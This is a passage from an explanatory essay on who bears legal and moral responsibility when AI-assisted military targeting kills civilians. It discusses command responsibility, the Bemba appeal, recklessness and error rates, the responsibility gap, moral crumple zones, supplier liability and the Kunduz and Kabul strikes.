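The difference matters for a commander who receives no warning and never asks. Amnesty International argued in a legal brief that customary law punishes commanders who are on notice of crimes but does not oblige them to look for crimes. A judgment of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, required that the superior have information that would at least alert them to the risk and show that further inquiries were needed. The "should have known" standard seems to require commanders to do more to find out.

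The ICC's main case on the doctrine ended in an acquittal. Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement whose troops murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges overturned the conviction by three votes to two, as the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) sets out.

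The majority held that many of the acts fell outside the charges, leaving one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It also found that the trial judges had made too little allowance for the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country, and had blamed Bemba because inquiries he ordered achieved little. The two dissenting judges thought the majority had accepted his arguments uncritically. They believed he had extensive power to stop the crimes, kept hearing about them and did far too little.

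The acquittal also ended the court's reparations proceedings, according to REDRESS's *Efforts to afford justice for sexual crimes in CAR must not stop*. The victims had suffered the same harm regardless of the verdict, so making compensation depend on a commander's conviction is risky.

By the judgment's reasoning, commanders who use AI from a distant headquarters are not guilty merely because they ordered a sensible check and somebody carried it out badly. But the same reasoning could also help a headquarters that orders checks and then sends so many targets that nobody has time to do the checks.

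### A machine commits no crimes

Command responsibility is hard to apply to the strike on the lorry. If the captain honestly believed what the screen showed, they probably committed no war crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. The program can't have committed one either, because the Rome Statute applies only to natural persons and software has no guilty mind.

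Some lawyers would extend the doctrine of command responsibility to autonomous weapons by treating the weapon as a subordinate. SIPRI sets out the objections. The doctrine requires an offence that somebody could be charged with, and nobody can punish a machine. The idea also conflicts with a principle that governments have agreed at the UN, that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

The doctrine still covers people who misuse a system. If officers on the night shift knowingly approve strikes on civilians and their commander learns of it, it makes no difference that software proposed the targets. Some scholars would extend the commander's duty to stay informed to the technology itself. In their view, a commander who knew that an update would make a weapon more accurate but did not install it could be negligent. The commander on the road had a good reason not to install the update,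 since nobody had tested the new version in snow.

In most cases a prosecutor would therefore have to rely on the commander's own decision to use the system. This is difficult because much careless conduct in war is unlawful without being a war crime. SIPRI notes that failing to verify a target can break the duty to take precautions, but neither treaty makes that failure a crime in itself. A court could still treat the failure as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians.

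Suppose the officer at the port sees the system select a boat with people aboard, has time to press stop, and does nothing. It is unsettled whether the officer's inaction amounts to launching an unlawful attack. Additional Protocol I requires states to act against grave breaches that result from someone failing to act when they had a duty to, but the drafters of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

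### Intent, recklessness and the error rate

Anyone who deliberately aims a weapon at civilians has the necessary intent, whatever the weapon. So does someone who is practically certain that an attack will hit civilians. On the refugee road, the program flags 109 vehicles, 100 of them civilian. A commander who knows this and orders an attack on every flagged vehicle can't credibly deny knowing that civilians would die.

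It is less clear whether a single strike meets the test for intent. One flag on that road has about a 92% chance of being wrong. In the civil-law systems SIPRI describes, harm that was "highly probable" can be enough, while English courts look for virtual certainty. The same order might therefore meet the test in one country and not in another.

Near the front, 36% of the flags are wrong. A commander who attacks a vehicle there on the flag alone thinks it is probably military but sees a serious risk that it isn't. Lawyers in common-law countries call this recklessness, which means foreseeing a harm and taking an unjustified risk of causing it.

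Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Under Additional Protocol I, the attacker must have acted "wilfully". The ICRC, in its commentary, and several tribunals have interpreted that word to include recklessness, although some scholars dispute this. The Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge", which many scholars think excludes recklessness. The order to attack the vehicle near the front could therefore be a war crime under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute.

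Repeated attacks make the problem harder. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten vehicles flagged near the front are all military is (90/140)¹⁰, or about 1%. A commander who attacks all ten is practically certain to hit a civilian, even though no single attack makes that certain.

It isn't clear that a court would consider the ten attacks together. If it did, it would need some limit, because every air force that flies enough missions knows that some bombs will go astray. One reasonable limit would be whether the commander could have reduced the risk with a feasible check. A pilot can't do much about a rare faulty fin, but an analyst could have looked at the ten vehicles through another camera.

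Negligence means failing to foresee a harm that a careful person would have foreseen. It is not enough for a war crime under either treaty, although some states punish it under their own criminal law and others treat it as a disciplinary matter. If even a careful person could not have foreseen the harm, no individual can be held criminally liable for it.

### Three commanders and one lorry

The usual test of an attacker's care is what a reasonable commander would have done in the circumstances with the information reasonably available at the time. SIPRI notes that scholars still debate this standard. The Cove holds that the standard still applies when an AI system recommends the target, but finds nothing in published Australian doctrine on how to apply it in such cases. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an inquiry like the one into the Minab strike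 would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output.

Suppose three commanders each order a strike on the same lorry on the refugee road, and only one of them knows the error rate.

A commander who knew that 92% of flags were wrong is not automatically the most culpable. If this commander required a second source, and another camera seemed to show a gun under the tarpaulin, the strike may have been a reasonable mistake. A commander who knew the error rate and attacked on the flag alone has no such defence. Prosecutors can use that knowledge as evidence, because it should have led the commander to protect the farm workers.

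A commander who never asked for the AI system's error rate acted unreasonably, since the figures were available. But ignorance may help this commander in criminal court, where a prosecutor must usually prove intent or knowledge, and this gives officers a bad reason not to ask.

Commanders who plead ignorance can sometimes still be held accountable. Courts in some countries treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. A disciplinary case requires proof only that someone neglected a duty. SIPRI notes that a legal review can lead to a manual on a system's lawful uses, and that departing from the manual can be evidence of what the user knew or intended. For example, if the manual forbids use in snow, a commander who used the program in snow will struggle to plead ignorance.

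The third commander asked and received a false answer, such as a test report that wrongly put the share of correct flags on roads like this one at nine in ten. Commanders can't repeat every test themselves, and SIPRI accepts that they may generally assume that testers and reviewers acted in good faith. It was therefore reasonable to rely on the report at first, but it would no longer be reasonable if the analysts had spent the night rejecting nine flags in ten.

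Lawyers disagree about how much technical knowledge a commander needs. Some think commanders should understand how an AI system reaches its results, while others think they only need to know its likely effects in the planned attack. The second standard seems more sensible, since few commanders could explain how a missile's seeker works either.

In the third case, blame should move to whoever wrote the false report, if that person knew or should have known it was false. But if the testers made an honest mistake and everybody after them passed the figure on in good faith, it is hard to find anyone who acted badly, even though the farm workers are dead.

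### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally blame a machine's maker or operator for the harm it does because they can predict and control its behavior. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn from experience, because neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what the machine will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm they do.

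Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an autonomous weapon that decides to bomb enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and could not control what it learned later. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

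Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues more broadly that no single actor can definitively be held responsible, because developers, operators and the machine each contribute to the result. This argument is less persuasive than Sparrow's, because several people can each be fully responsible for one crime, as when one plans a robbery and another drives the car.

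**Responsibility for deployment.** The strongest reply is that commanders answer for the decision to use an unpredictable system. Filler points out that the law has never required a weapon to have intentions, but does require commanders to foresee its effects reasonably well. On this view, if nobody can predict what a system will do in a given place, the commander is at fault for using it there, whereas Sparrow treats that unpredictability as an excuse.

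The reply works especially well for errors that occur at a known rate. The staff could have predicted roughly how many civilian vehicles the program would flag, even though nobody could have predicted that it would flag this particular lorry. The commander answers for accepting that number and for what the force did about it.

One hard case remains, where a carefully tested system fails in a way that nobody could have expected. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a well-made shell lands in the wrong field. Sparrow could answer that a shell makes no choices, whereas the weapon he imagines decides to kill for its own reasons. That would be a real moral difference, but a program that misclassifies a tarpaulin as armour is much more like the shell.

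**Shared responsibility.** Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable design faults, operators for judgments in the field, commanders for authorisation, and states for laws and institutions. The British teaching case *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* divides responsibility similarly. Dividing it this way makes it easier to see what each person should have done, but it can also leave everyone with a share too small to carry any consequence. Both sources therefore insist that commanders remain ultimately accountable for their decisions.

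In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed proposes "imputed accountability", which would also keep people answerable for killings by autonomous weapons.

A general could promise to resign if the port's defences killed a fisherman. But a signature doesn't make someone criminally guilty of a malfunction they could not have foreseen. Someone who volunteers to take the blame could also shield a colleague who was at fault.

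Accepting responsibility in advance makes more sense for a state than for an officer. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states should be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if nobody acted wilfully. The farm workers' families could then receive compensation without a captain being found guilty. State liability wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the deaths, but it would meet victims' need for compensation, which the Bemba acquittal left unmet.

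### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish worried more that the wrong person would be blamed than that nobody would. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

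One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although a light on their control panel had led them to believe a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

The Army board that recommended a reprimand after a Patriot missile killed an American pilot in 2003 may have done something similar, since the crews had followed their training. Filler describes a wider version of the problem, in which senior leaders plead that they knew or controlled too little, and their subordinates are held accountable. It would be easy to blame the captain who had 90 seconds to approve an ally's recommendation, and much harder to find the officer who decided how many targets to send.

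A fair way to judge operators is to ask whether they had the time, information and authority to do otherwise. If the captain had six minutes and a working second camera and never looked, it is reasonable to blame the captain. If the captain had 90 seconds and no other source, most of the blame belongs to whoever set up the work that way, but the captain still bears some because he or she could have refused to approve the strike.

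Elish's idea can also become an excuse for people who share the blame when a system fails. The *Gettysburg*'s identification equipment had failed, but investigators still thought people could have prevented the shootdown.

### Developers, suppliers and approving officials

Prosecutors would find it hard to convict a developer of a war crime. The most suitable charge under the Rome Statute is probably aiding and abetting, which requires that the helper acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Carelessly testing the vehicle-finding program would not meet that requirement, though deliberately tuning it to pick out refugees might.

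Even then, a prosecutor would have to connect the engineer's work, perhaps done years earlier in peacetime, to a crime in a particular war. SIPRI adds that many teams may build one system, sometimes for different purposes, and that commanders can change its settings later. If the captain's headquarters made the detector more sensitive, the supplier can argue that the force was no longer using the product as tested.

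Civil lawsuits are also hard to win, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by families of the Iran Air passengers against the government and companies that helped build Aegis. A suit by the farm workers' families would probably fail too.

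The government has more power over a supplier than victims do, because it can write duties into the contract and stop buying. The *Boyle* rule also gives suppliers a good reason to disclose faults, because responsibility for a disclosed fault passes to the buyer. Anthropic warned the Pentagon that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so an official who used one that way would find it hard to call a failure unforeseeable.

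Approving officials decide which failure rate is acceptable and where the force may use a system, but they face little personal risk if it goes wrong. An official who approved a system only for open desert and never told the commander about that limit is unlikely to face a criminal court, because a prosecutor would have to show that the official knew of a crime that had not yet happened. The official is more likely to be dismissed or questioned by legislators.

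A state can also be held responsible for a poor legal review, but SIPRI considers this unlikely while governments have no agreed standard for an adequate review.

### Who was punished for Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes show how these forms of accountability work when nobody can blame an AI system. On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. Doctors Without Borders, which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike on a white Toyota killed an aid worker, Zemerai Ahmadi, and nine other civilians.

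| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10, including seven children |
| Official explanation | Human error, made worse by failures of process and equipment | Errors in communication and in confirming the target |
| Official finding on fault | Some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but committed no war crime | No misconduct or negligence |
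| Criminal trials | None | None |
| Other penalties | 16 service members, including a general | None |

The US military's own investigation found that none of the personnel involved in the Kunduz strike knew they were attacking a hospital, according to CENTCOM's (2016) summary. CENTCOM explained that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. This leaves out the dispute over whether recklessness also counts. On the ICRC's reading, someone can break the law wilfully by foreseeing a serious risk to civilians and accepting it. The summary doesn't show whether anyone at Kunduz did that.

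The penalties for the hospital attack were mostly mild. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reported that one officer was suspended from command and sent out of Afghanistan, six people went to counselling, seven received letters of reprimand and two had to retrain. CENTCOM, however, reported that five people were sent out of the theatre. The military also made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

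After the Kabul drone strike, the US military first announced that it had removed an imminent threat from Islamic State's Afghan branch, then admitted on 17 September that the strike was a mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said's review found a series of errors, including the crew's failure to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). The NZ Herald reported that Said concluded neither misconduct nor negligence had caused the strike.

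Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command for recommendations. They proposed improvements to strike operations but did not recommend disciplining anyone (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*). Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said he did not expect "issues of personal accountability" (Martinez, 2021, *No punishments for deadly US drone strike in Kabul*).

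There is a case for that leniency. Three days before the Kabul strike, a bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans, and the crew thought they were watching preparations for another attack. If commanders punish every honest mistake, officers will hide mistakes, and some will hesitate when the threat is real. But the review blamed breakdowns in a process that someone was in charge of, and a senior officer could have answered for them administratively, as Filler's sleeping captain does.

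The officers who judged these cases also belonged to the organisations involved. General John Campbell commanded American forces in Afghanistan when they bombed the hospital. He ordered the investigation, approved its findings and decided what to do about 12 of the 16 people. The three generals who led the investigation came from outside Afghanistan, but the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry, according to RFE/RL.

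### Whether AI creates the gap

Nobody stood trial for Kunduz or Kabul, although investigators could question the people who had made the decisions and no machine-learning system complicated the evidence. Much of the accountability gap therefore exists even without AI. It covers conduct that is careless but not criminal, and armed forces usually decide for themselves how to handle such cases.

Filler goes further and argues that any accountability gap around AI comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. That is mostly right, because institutions choose who investigates, whether senior officers lose their posts and whether families receive compensation. But the high standard of proof for war crimes comes from treaties, and there are good reasons not to imprison soldiers for every mistake.

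AI can widen the accountability gap by spreading a decision over more people and more years. If software fails to detect a child, its developers, its testers and the officer who chose the threshold may each have reasonably relied on someone else.

AI can also narrow the accountability gap. A tired crew's chance of missing a child is usually unknown, so a commander can honestly call the result an unforeseen error. If tests show that a program misses one child in five, a commander who relies on it alone has knowingly accepted that risk. A prosecutor still might not be able to prove a war crime, but a disciplinary board would have a specific decision to judge.

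In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) want governments to set out who must do what, and when, from an autonomous weapon's development through its use. They would also rule out designs that make it impossible to trace a harmful failure to its cause, which could exclude some machine-learning methods.

The scheme is for autonomous weapons, but it would also suit the program on the road. The supplier would have to disclose its error rates, and the approving official would have to pass on any restrictions. The staff would estimate the civilian traffic. The commander would set the limits and the pace of work, and the captain would make the checks that this pace allowed. Each duty would have a named person responsible for it before the first strike, so that an officer who neglected one could not later claim it was somebody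 else's.
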